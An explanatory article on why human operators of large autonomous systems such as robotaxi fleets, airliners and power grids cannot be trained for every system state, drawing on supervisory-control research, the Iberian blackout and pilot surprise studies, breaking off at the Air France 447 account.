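# Human oversight of large autonomous systems: why operators cannot be trained for every system state

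## What the operator of an autonomous system is asked to do

The human operator of an autonomous system sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when the automation fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. Operators include pilots, control-room staff and the agents who advise driverless cars remotely. A robotaxi steers itself through traffic, an autopilot holds an airliner on course for hours, and automatic controls keep a nuclear reactor within its limits, but in each case an organisation still keeps an operator on duty. Much of the time the operator has little to do, but when a problem does arise, it may be one that neither the operator nor the designers have met before.

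### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on the idea from the 1960s. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives a strict definition, in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop.

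A control loop is the cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the result. In manual control, a person carries out this cycle. The driver of an ordinary car, for example, sees the car drift, turns the wheel a little, sees the effect and corrects again, hundreds of times in a journey. In supervisory control, a computer runs the cycle through its own sensors and motors, and can respond to new information without waiting for a person. The person's work changes from continuous control, which takes practised hands and eyes, to occasional and mostly mental tasks.

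The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The simplest mechanical case in Sheridan and Hennessy's report is a lift attendant who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which stops the automatic closing and reverses it. The attendant can see everything that matters at a glance. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded, however, that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of every event at once, and may be unable to weigh all the factors in a decision even with all the information available. The supervisor also sees and acts only through the computer, and so may not know how it is carrying out an order.

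### The tasks that remain

Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the experience so as to plan better. Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short essay on the field, counts six, because he lists the diagnosis of problems separately. The separation is useful, since (as Bainbridge (1983) pointed out) finding a fault and steadying a process by hand call on different skills. In the order in which an operator meets them, the tasks are these:

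1. Set goals: choose the destination, the route, the output or the mission, and enter it.
2. Monitor: follow what the machine is doing and make small adjustments.
3. Notice trouble: recognise that something has departed from what it should be.
4. Diagnose: work out what has happened, at least well enough to choose a response.
5. Act: advise the machine, take over from it, or shut it down.

Monitoring and noticing are listed separately because an operator can watch a display carefully and still miss an important reading, and because designers can assign the noticing to an alarm or to the machine. The tasks also run on different timescales. Operators monitor and adjust in a short, repeating cycle, while the lessons of an incident may take far longer to be included in the next plan.

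### One request from a robotaxi

*Fleet response* (2024), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, gives an ordinary example of how a modern system divides these tasks. A car approaches a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern that might close a lane or shift it to one side.

The remote agent sets no goals, because the rider has already chosen the destination and Waymo's engineers have written the rules by which the car drives. The agent also does not monitor continuously any vehicle or set of vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The car's software detects that it cannot interpret the cones with confidence and sends a question about which lane they close.

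The agent has to diagnose the problem, and may have been dealing with a different car in a different city a moment earlier. The agent can look at live pictures from the exterior cameras, view a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and rewind the video to see how the scene came about. Diagnosis requires situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Here the agent has to see the cones, understand which lane they close, and expect the traffic in that lane to merge.

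The agent may answer by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposing a path. This is remote assistance rather than remote driving, because the software keeps driving throughout, checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and can reject it. If the advice does not resolve the situation, the car may stop, and Waymo may have to send roadside staff to take over in person and retrieve it manually. Waymo reports that its software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

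A remote operator can answer a vehicle's question wrongly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident but does not explain the agent's answer.

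*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven driverless-vehicle companies, treated this case as a reason to doubt all seven companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One incident cannot show how often this safeguard fails, but it does point to a limit. The software sent the question because it had not resolved it alone, so it is poorly placed to catch a wrong answer.

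Agents also handle the aftermath of accidents. When a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Approving, vetoing and waiting for a request

Waymo's agents occupy one of three roles that an operator can have, and the difference between the roles lies mainly in who has to notice the trouble. (Researchers have also drawn up finer scales, called levels of automation.)

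An operator who must approve each proposed action before it takes effect is often called a human "in the loop". The system waits for each decision, so it can act no faster than the operator can decide.

An operator is "on the loop" when the machine goes ahead unless they veto its action. This arrangement protects people only while the operator is watching and understands what they see.

The third kind of operator acts when a machine sends a request. A small staff therefore doesn't have to watch many machines, but the arrangement relies on each machine to detect when it needs help. If a car's software misreads a scene with high confidence, nothing triggers a request. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) drew attention to the related limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

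Real systems mix the roles. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's design for automating safety-critical work, the human sets the intent and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system. Waymo's cars can treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requested confirmation first. This added a small approval step to an on-request system. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its service.

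In December 2025 a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and their confirmation requests came in a concentrated spike. This created a backlog, and delays for cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The power cut was a common-cause event, meaning one that disturbs many machines at the same time. Requesting confirmation made sense for one car at one junction but became a problem when many cars did it at once.

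### What makes a system large

A fleet is a group of autonomous machines that one organisation runs and a shared pool of people supervises. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that the fleet had reached 4,000 by October and that the company planned to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

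Robotaxis in a fleet share software, so a mistake in the code is present in every car that runs it. By contrast, if a thousand lifts in separate buildings each have their own wiring, a fault in one has nothing to do with the rest. In December 2025, for example, after reports that its robotaxis were passing stopped school buses, Waymo issued a recall that consisted of a software update for 3,067 vehicles. Grosvenor and colleagues cite the same problem in the digital controls of nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. Fleets also share communications, so a network failure can cut off operators' advice just when many cars need it.

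Machines in a large system also get in one another's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut. Freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which Smith observed is hard for a company that treats each vehicle as independent. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote in 1984 that complexity grows with the number of subsystems, the coupling between them, and the delay and uncertainty in what passes from one to another. They added that a layered system tends to hide activity on its other levels from anyone working at one of them. This is efficient in normal operation, but it makes it very difficult for the supervisor to tell what state the system is in when conditions are abnormal.

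The system state is the condition of all the parts at one moment, including their operating modes, faults and surroundings. For the car at the construction site, it includes the position of the cones, the speed of the traffic, the software version, a smeared camera lens and the strength of the radio link. For the fleet, it includes all of that for every car, plus the city's power supply and the length of the queue for help. Many differences between states don't affect what the operator should do, but some are decisive, and the operator may not know in advance which.

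### Where the evidence comes from

The study of operators draws on five main settings, and the job differs from one to the next.

- In robotaxi fleets, remote agents answer requests from cars, and colleagues go out to the cars that stay stuck.
- With groups of uncrewed aircraft, operators assign missions and delegate decisions. Voshell, Tittle and Roth, in *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, envisage authority that moves between several tiers of people and aircraft as a battle develops, and Grosvenor and colleagues have coordinated teams of 200 aircraft in simulation.
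- On flight decks, pilots enter the route and the targets for speed and height, watch what the automation does with them, and change its mode or fly by hand when it does something they do not want.
- In nuclear control rooms, automatic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities, after which the operators take the follow-up actions; less threatening failures, Sheridan and Hennessy noted, are theirs to manage entirely.
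- In power-grid control rooms, operators watch flows and voltages across a region, direct generation and switching, and in the last resort cut off some customers to keep the supply to the others.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that aviation and nuclear power have decades of research on these problems. Much of what psychologists know about operators therefore comes from crews in charge of a single aircraft or plant, which has many interacting parts but is not a fleet. The findings about attention and skill may well apply to someone who serves hundreds of cars, but the staffing and procedures used in aviation and nuclear power may not.

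The settings also differ in what happens if the operator can do nothing useful. Designers of driverless cars rely on a minimal risk condition, the state a machine should reach when it cannot continue. For a car, this typically means pulling off to the side of the road, as Senator Markey's office explains. An airliner cannot stop in mid-flight. A reactor can shut down within seconds, but its fuel still needs cooling for a long time afterwards. A grid that switches itself off causes the blackout its operators are there to prevent.

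Even for cars, the definition is not settled. Smith has argued for four years that it needs a minimum standard, so that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, could not count as having reached safety. The wording is also changing. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One amendment to the text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle rules, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term implies only that the risk has been reduced, not that it is as low as it can be.

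Where stopping the system is not safe enough, safety depends on the operator, so it matters whether the operator's control is real. Human control is meaningful when people can actually influence what a system does and can fairly bear responsibility for it. Gaube and colleagues hold that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the power to carry it out. They warn that giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control. An operator who has a working stop button but does not know what is happening has the power without the understanding. Operators usually gain that understanding through training, but training cannot cover every condition. This raises the questions of which conditions it can prepare them for and what designers and organisations should do about the rest.

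## Why there are more system states than anyone can rehearse

Each extra part multiplies the number of states a system can be in. Suppose a system has n parts, and each part can be in any one of k modes. Each of the first part's k modes can occur with any of the second part's k modes, which makes k × k combinations. Each further part multiplies the total by k again, so n parts give kⁿ states.

A driverless vehicle might have five modes: driving, waiting for a remote agent's answer, stopped with a fault, cut off from the network, or parked. One such vehicle has 5 states, two have 25 between them, and three have 125. A small fleet of 20 has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. An operator who practised each state for ten minutes, without a break, would need about 1.8 billion years. Even at one second per state, the training would take three million years. For a fleet of 4,000, about the size of Waymo's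 in October 2026, the number of states has 2,796 digits.

Ten yes-or-no facts about the surroundings, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining and whether the power is out, multiply the count again by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The order of events matters too, and five events can happen in 120 different orders. The same events in a different order can leave the operator knowing different things. If the network fails before a stranded car asks for help, the operator never receives the question. If it fails just afterwards, the operator has the question but cannot send an answer.

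### The list is incomplete

The formula assumes that someone has listed every part and every mode. Designers base these lists on what they know, so they can leave out a part that nobody monitors, a mode that nobody intended, or an effect that one part has on another through a shared power supply. An operator who had rehearsed every state on the list could still meet one that is not on it. This problem is deeper than the number of states, because more practice cannot solve it and a simulator can only present faults its programmers know how to model.

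In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why the lists stay incomplete. He classified technologies along two dimensions, one of which is whether their parts interact in linear or complex ways. Interactions on an assembly line are mostly linear. When one station stops, the next one runs out of work, and everybody can see why. In a chemical plant or a reactor, parts also affect one another in ways that no designer planned and no operator can readily see. For instance, a leak from one pipe may wet the instruments of an unrelated system.

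Perrow's other dimension is coupling. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US government summary of the book for hospitals, explains that in a tightly coupled system, a process that has started must finish within a certain time. Complex interactions leave operators unsure what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them little time to find out. Perrow held that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine unexpectedly. He called this a "normal" accident because it follows from the nature of the system, not because it happens often.

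Perrow also argued that extra warnings and safeguards, the usual engineering remedy, add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. Adding a safety device with two modes doubles the number of system states, which partly supports his argument. But the extra states do not by themselves make a plant more dangerous, because the device may prevent far more harm than its failures cause. A more serious weakness of the theory is that complexity and coupling have no agreed unit of measurement, so it is easier to identify them after an accident than to use them to predict one.

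### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. A 49-member Expert Panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, investigated the collapse and published its final report in March 2026.

The immediate problem was excessive voltage. Operators of an alternating-current grid control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of the power flow that builds up magnetic and electric fields in equipment instead of delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so when they generated less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

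In the half hour before the collapse, power and frequency twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France cut cross-border exports and reconnected internal lines. The swings died away, but these measures raised voltages, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), Power Magazine's detailed account of the final report. A lightly loaded high-voltage line tends to supply reactive power to the grid, so reconnecting lines and reducing the flow along them can both raise the voltage.

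The rest took less than a minute and a half. From 12:32:00 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, gives the times of the disconnections that followed:

- At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada.
- At 12:33:16, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
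- At 12:33:17, another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces.
- At 12:33:19, the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were all open.

Each loss of generation also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protective devices disconnected other plants. The loss of synchronism came only 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection.

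Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and Spanish operators switched them by hand. The operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage was low during the earlier swings, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service. Connecting the rest was a suitable remedy, but there was no time to do it. The state of the grid at that moment thus depended on the order of the morning's events as well as on which equipment was working.

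Automatic defences did no better. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and the standard emergency plan disconnects customers to restore the balance. Power Magazine reports that these plans worked as designed in both countries, but their designers had prepared mainly for falling frequency. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can push an already high voltage higher.

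Grid operators plan by the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component, rather than trying to prepare for every state. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 such losses to check, but 499,500 possible pairs of losses and about 166 million triples. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that an accumulation of circumstances had taken the system far beyond N-1.

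Red Eléctrica had its own conduct to defend, and the size of the disturbance complicates its account. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, points out that Spanish rules require the system to withstand the loss of 3,000 MW of generation after a short circuit. The three groups of disconnections in ENTSO-E's list add up to about 2,000 MW, so in lost power alone the disturbance was smaller than one the grid already had to survive. The requirement did not account for the absorption of reactive power that was lost along with the generation.

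### How new the blackout was

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the Iberian blackout was the first in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area, the interconnected grid that covers most of the mainland, to result from a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato (2026), in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, go further and call it the first blackout in history caused by overvoltage. Another followed on 18 May 2025, when North Macedonia lost power after its grid exceeded its voltage limit and the transformers between its two main networks disconnected (ENTSO-E, 2026).

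The Iberian operators had seen some of the conditions behind the blackout before it happened. Rouco and colleagues describe rapid, uncontrolled voltage swings in the week before the blackout and an alarm as early as 31 January. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes control-room recordings in which technicians also noticed irregularities in January. Pinedo and Lombardi (2026) reported that an inquiry by the opposition-controlled Spanish Senate concluded that the blackout resulted from a known vulnerability and was not an unforeseeable accident.

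*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025, later revised to take account of the final report) offers the most useful way to reconcile these views by separating the event's exact path from its mechanism. The minute-by-minute path would have been hard to predict, because swings, countermeasures, falling output and local protection settings interacted in a way that no single indicator showed. But the mechanism was visible beforehand in plants that did not respond to voltage, reactors that needed manual switching, and a very small margin between permitted voltages and those at which generators disconnected.

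Perrow's theory therefore only partly fits the blackout. The interactions were complex and the coupling was extremely tight, but better preparation, which need not have meant more drills, could have removed several of the weaknesses. The panel judged manual voltage control too slow for the last 38 seconds, so even an operator who had rehearsed that exact sequence would have had to act before it began.

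T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) notes that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in one group of disconnections had tripped. Many small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. Anyone listing possible system states on 27 April, the day before the blackout, would have had trouble including equipment that operators could not see.

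### States that change after training

Even a complete list of states would go out of date. If an update gave each of the 20 vehicles a sixth mode, the fleet would have 6²⁰ states, 38 times as many as before. An update can also change what a vehicle does in an existing mode, as Waymo's school-bus recall did. Any agent who had learnt the old behaviour then had to unlearn it, even though the cars looked the same from the outside.

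Learned components make changes in a system's behaviour harder to describe. Engineers do not write out the modes of a neural network that recognises objects. Training on examples sets its many numerical parameters, and nobody can use them to list every scene that will produce a strange result. Retraining the network to correct one mistake can also change its output for scenes it used to handle well. If its parameters stay fixed between updates, the network does at least give the same response to the same input during that time.

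*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to identify the assumptions behind them. It found that testers do not need a list of every behaviour, but they do need the range of behaviour to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole. An AI agent that stores memories of earlier tasks is a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Such agents may also choose new tools or information sources after approval. The paper is about testing, but an operator's experience is also a sample of the system's behaviour and, like test results, it becomes outdated as the system changes.

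### Why most states need no separate practice

Most of the 9.5 × 10¹³ states, though, call for the same response as many others, so nobody needs to practise them all. If one car has a flat tyre, the operator sends someone to change it, and it rarely matters which car it is or what the other nineteen are doing. If the vehicles are interchangeable, only the number in each mode matters. The fleet then has just 10,626 different states, and practising each for ten minutes would take 1,771 hours, a little under a year of full-time work. Vehicles that block one another are not interchangeable, but the reduction is still very large. Symptom-based procedures, which tie emergency instructions to what operators can observe, also rely on many states calling for the same response.

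Software testers have faced this problem for decades, and their results provide evidence for the argument. Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied how many conditions had to coincide before a program failed. His slides on NASA's website describe a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. The device may have had dozens of other settings, but a test needed only those two conditions to expose the fault.

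Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that combinations of relatively few conditions had triggered the software failures in a variety of fields. They argued that if n or fewer factors trigger every fault, testing all combinations of n factors is effectively as good as testing everything, provided that each factor has few distinct values. NIST has since examined thousands of failure reports, and its *Our Research Program* states that all or nearly all of the failures involved at most six factors. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which testing every pair of factors could identify between 50% and 97% of faults.

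Covering every pair of settings takes few tests, because each test covers many pairs at once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) gave an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols, which can be combined in eight ways. Four well-chosen combinations include every pair.

The same method works for the fleet. Twenty vehicles form 190 pairs, and each pair can be in 25 combinations of modes, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. A training scenario puts each vehicle in one mode, so it covers one combination per pair, or 190 in total. Covering all 4,750 therefore takes at least 4,750 ÷ 190 = 25 scenarios.

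In fact, 45 scenarios are enough. For five vehicles with five modes each, there is a set of 25 scenarios that covers every pair of modes exactly once for any two vehicles, and in five of those scenarios all the vehicles share a mode. Suppose the 20 vehicles are arranged in four rows of five. In the first batch of 25 scenarios, all the vehicles in a column have the modes of one vehicle in the five-vehicle set, with a different vehicle for each column. A second batch of 25 does the same by rows. Any two vehicles are in different rows or different columns, so at least one batch covers all their pairs of modes. The five scenarios with every vehicle in the same mode occur in both batches, and removing the duplicates leaves 45. At ten minutes each, they take seven and a half hours.

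Covering combinations of more vehicles requires more scenarios. If each vehicle has five modes, any t vehicles have 5ᵗ combinations of modes. Each scenario shows only one of these, so covering them all takes at least 5ᵗ scenarios.

| Vehicles whose modes must appear in every combination | Fewest possible scenarios | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 125 | 21 hours |
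| 4 | 625 | 104 hours |
| 6 | 15,625 | 2,604 hours |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 1.8 billion years |

An operator could plausibly rehearse every pair and perhaps every triple. Combinations of six, the largest that NIST reports, would take more than a year of full-time practice even with the theoretical minimum number of tests. Computers can easily run that many, which is one reason the method suits software better than people.

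### Where coverage stops

Combinatorial coverage applies only to the factors someone has listed and the values someone has chosen for them. In LogiGear Magazine's interview *D. Richard Kuhn*, Kuhn warned against overselling the results and said that the selection of test values is critical unless a variable has only a few distinct values. Grid voltage is continuous, and in Spain a difference of a few kilovolts could determine whether a plant stayed connected or tripped.

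The blackout is consistent with Kuhn's finding that few factors matter. In work commissioned by two Spanish power companies, Rouco calculated how much generation the southern grid could have lost before its voltage went out of control. The generation schedule of 30 April, when five gas-fired units were connected in Andalusia, would have raised that margin at one substation from 1,268 MW to 2,758 MW. Undoing the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour would have raised it to 2,964 MW. If those figures are right, a few conditions largely caused the blackout, and a drill that combined them would have been very instructive. But whoever wrote the drill would have had to include both the number of gas-fired units and the reactor switching.

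Albustami and Taha built a tool that does this kind of search by computer, predicting which events in a library would start a cascade of overvoltage disconnections. In simulations of four test grids, it flagged all 55 dangerous events in a set of 185, but it can screen only the events in its library. It also needs measurements from inside the power plants. With data from the transmission side alone, there was too little information to reach a conclusion about 98% of the plants. Better tools can therefore add considerably to the list of known states, provided the events and measurements are available.

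The comparison with software testing is also weak because engineers can fix a fault once for every copy of the program, whereas an operator has to recognise the combination, learn the response and remember it. One scenario may contain 190 pairs of modes, but a trainee who works through it will not learn how to handle every pair.

### How many responses a controller needs

Many states can share a response, so the number of different responses a controller needs matters more than the number of states. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set a lower limit on the responses needed with his law of requisite variety. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a paper on governing fleets of AI agents, states the law in its usual form: a regulator can hold a variable within bounds only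 if its responses have as much variety, meaning as many distinguishable possibilities, as the disturbances it must absorb.

The exact version assumes that under any one response, different disturbances always produce different outcomes. If there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the controller must use the same response for at least D/R of the disturbances, and those produce at least D/R different outcomes. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, for example, at least 4 outcomes remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

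A fleet operator does not necessarily need 9.5 × 10¹³ responses, because one response can deal with several disturbances. Sending a mechanic, for example, deals with a flat tyre on any of the 20 cars. The operator also needs fewer responses if a range of outcomes is acceptable, and automation can handle most disturbances before they reach a person.

Telukunta and colleagues conclude from the law that unaided human oversight of such fleets fails structurally. They propose a test in which the variety of human responses, multiplied by whatever tools add, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. The test is too strict if it counts harmless behaviours, or counts separately those that call for the same response. Their conclusion may still be right for a particular fleet, but someone would first have to count the different responses its disturbances require.

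Besides having enough responses, the controller must choose the right one in time. The Spanish operators had reactors that would have lowered the voltage, but could not connect them within seconds.

On the other hand, operators can combine actions they know into responses they have never practised. Someone who knows ten basic actions and can carry out any three in sequence has 1,000 possible responses, because actions multiply in the same way as system states. To choose among these responses in an unfamiliar state, the operator must be able to predict what each would do. Ashby and Roger Conant later argued that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. For a human operator, this means knowing how the parts affect one another as well as which drill goes with which alarm.

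## Why practising known faults leaves operators unprepared for others

Operators learn how the parts of a system affect one another mainly by controlling it, and automation takes most of that work away from them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, worked out what this means for training in process plants and on flight decks. Other researchers had cited the paper about 1,800 times by November 2016.

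Her starting point is that designers automate whatever they can work out how to and leave the rest to the operator. What is left may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting. One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails, and the job gives the operator very little chance to become good at it.

### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions, and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots and corrects too far, so the output swings around the target. The difference is largely skill in judging the size and timing of corrections, and this skill fades without use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may therefore be a novice again. On taking over, this operator may set the plant swinging and then be unable to tell whether the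 fault or their own corrections are to blame. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary control did.

Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, relates this passage to an accident on the cruise ship Crown Princess, which he helped investigate for the NTSB. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic steering system, raised its turn limit to silence some alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too far and took the wheel, as operators are taught to do. His corrections made the swings larger, and the ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The mate did not know about the settings, so this may have contributed to the accident as much as his lack of practice.

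An operator who meets an unusual problem has to work out a response from what they know about the process. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Operators will mostly not understand or remember classroom theory without practical exercises. The people watching automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand before. Bainbridge feared that the plants relied on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

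Simulators can replace some of the lost practice. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but trainees need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Still pictures of a control panel are enough for learning to recognise faults from steady readings, but a trainee who must spot changes over time needs a simulator whose display changes.

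Bainbridge noted that "unknown faults cannot be simulated". Even when engineers have predicted a fault, they may not know how the real plant would behave if they have never experienced it. The simulator then shows their best guess, which the trainee may learn as fact. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so organisations expect operators to notice when a procedure does not fit and to fill in what is missing. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

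She concludes that the most successful automation "may need the greatest investment in human operator training", because operators of a very reliable system get almost no practice in controlling the process and thinking about it. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty.

Suppose a machine needs a takeover once in 500 hours. An operator who supervises it for 1,500 hours a year gets three real takeovers annually. If engineers make the machine a hundred times more reliable, the same operator gets one in about 33 years, and nearly all the practice has to come from training. That training costs far more per takeover because there are so few of them. The expense is easy to justify for a reactor or an airliner, but harder to justify for a car that can usually stop at the roadside. Bainbridge's claim is qualified with "may", so it allows for both cases.

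### Which skills fade

The claim about knowledge holds up well, but the claim about manual skill is too strong for pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Most, even those who seldom practised, were somewhat rusty but still competent at steering and scanning their instruments.

The pilots did much worse at the mental work. None of them regularly practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, and only one completed an arrival, an approach and a missed approach that way without a significant error. When all the airspeed readings failed together, 15 of the 16 followed the false figures until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times. Those who said they practised puzzling instrument faults in their regular training did no better than the others.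 This may be because such practice covers a few familiar failures and does not carry over to different ones.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in 2013. Kinney (2018) describes the design in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*. Nine captains and nine first officers faced three emergencies that airlines drill routinely: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift; wind shear near the ground, where the wind changes suddenly; and an engine failure on take-off. The experimenters presented these emergencies both as airline training does and in unexpected forms that a pilot could meet in real flight.

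*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that Casner and his colleagues recorded how long pilots took to detect and correct each problem, the height lost, the angle of the nose, the errors made and the percentage of successful recoveries. Pilots responded correctly and consistently when an event happened as they had practised it. When it came unexpectedly, they responded more slowly, less appropriately and less consistently, and some could not recognise what was happening. The researchers suspected that airlines present each emergency so uniformly that pilots learn one set of signs and one response by rote.

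Kinney objects that the experimenters told the pilots nobody was assessing their skills, which may have lowered their effort. Kinney also objects that the second pilot, who was working for the experimenters, helped only when asked, whereas a real crew would solve the problem together. If the second pilot did this in both the expected and unexpected versions of each emergency, the limited help cannot easily explain the gap in performance between the versions, but it may well have made the unexpected ones harder than they would be on a real flight.

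In a 2014 test by Schroeder and colleagues, 73% of pilots applied the correct procedure for two kinds of stall at their first attempt in training, and instructors then brought everyone up to standard. Later, the pilots prepared for an event they expected at 480 feet. A strong tailwind stalled the aircraft at 2,100 feet instead, and only 22% used the correct recovery. No comparison group faced the same tailwind with a warning, so the fall from 73% to 22% reflects both surprise and a different, possibly harder stall.

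Operators sometimes avoid disaster even when they depart from the procedure. In a 2017 experiment by Landman and colleagues, about a quarter of surprised pilots did not follow the standard stall recovery properly, yet the pilots recovered without a major loss of height.

Casner's explanation for the poorer responses fits Kinney's findings better than panic alone does. Kinney measured heart rate, pupil size and eye movements in private and commercial pilots, and found signs of startle when an engine failed unexpectedly. The pilots performed worse in the unexpected events, but those with the strongest bodily reactions did not perform worst. During an unexpected stall, the pilots' eye movements suggested that they had not recognised it. These results came from a simulator, which may not frighten people as a real emergency would.

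Experience did not help the pilots in Kinney's study either. In 2003, McKinney and Davis found a more specific pattern in US Air Force accident reports. Pilots with more flying hours handled an emergency better if they had practised the whole emergency, but the extra hours made no difference when a practised malfunction was part of a wider situation that was new to them.

Training programmes can also concentrate on the wrong causes. Engine failure is the classic reason for practising abandoning a take-off at high speed. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* reports that engine malfunctions caused only two of 175 such events in a collection of business-jet reports, and that tyre failures are four times as likely as engine failures. The manoeuvre may be the same, but a burst tyre can damage the aircraft and change how it handles. A pilot who has practised only engine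 failures knows how to abandon a take-off but lacks the knowledge to judge when to do it.

### Air France 447: a known fault in the wrong place

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings were inconsistent, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night, while the captain was resting. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell for about three and a half minutes.

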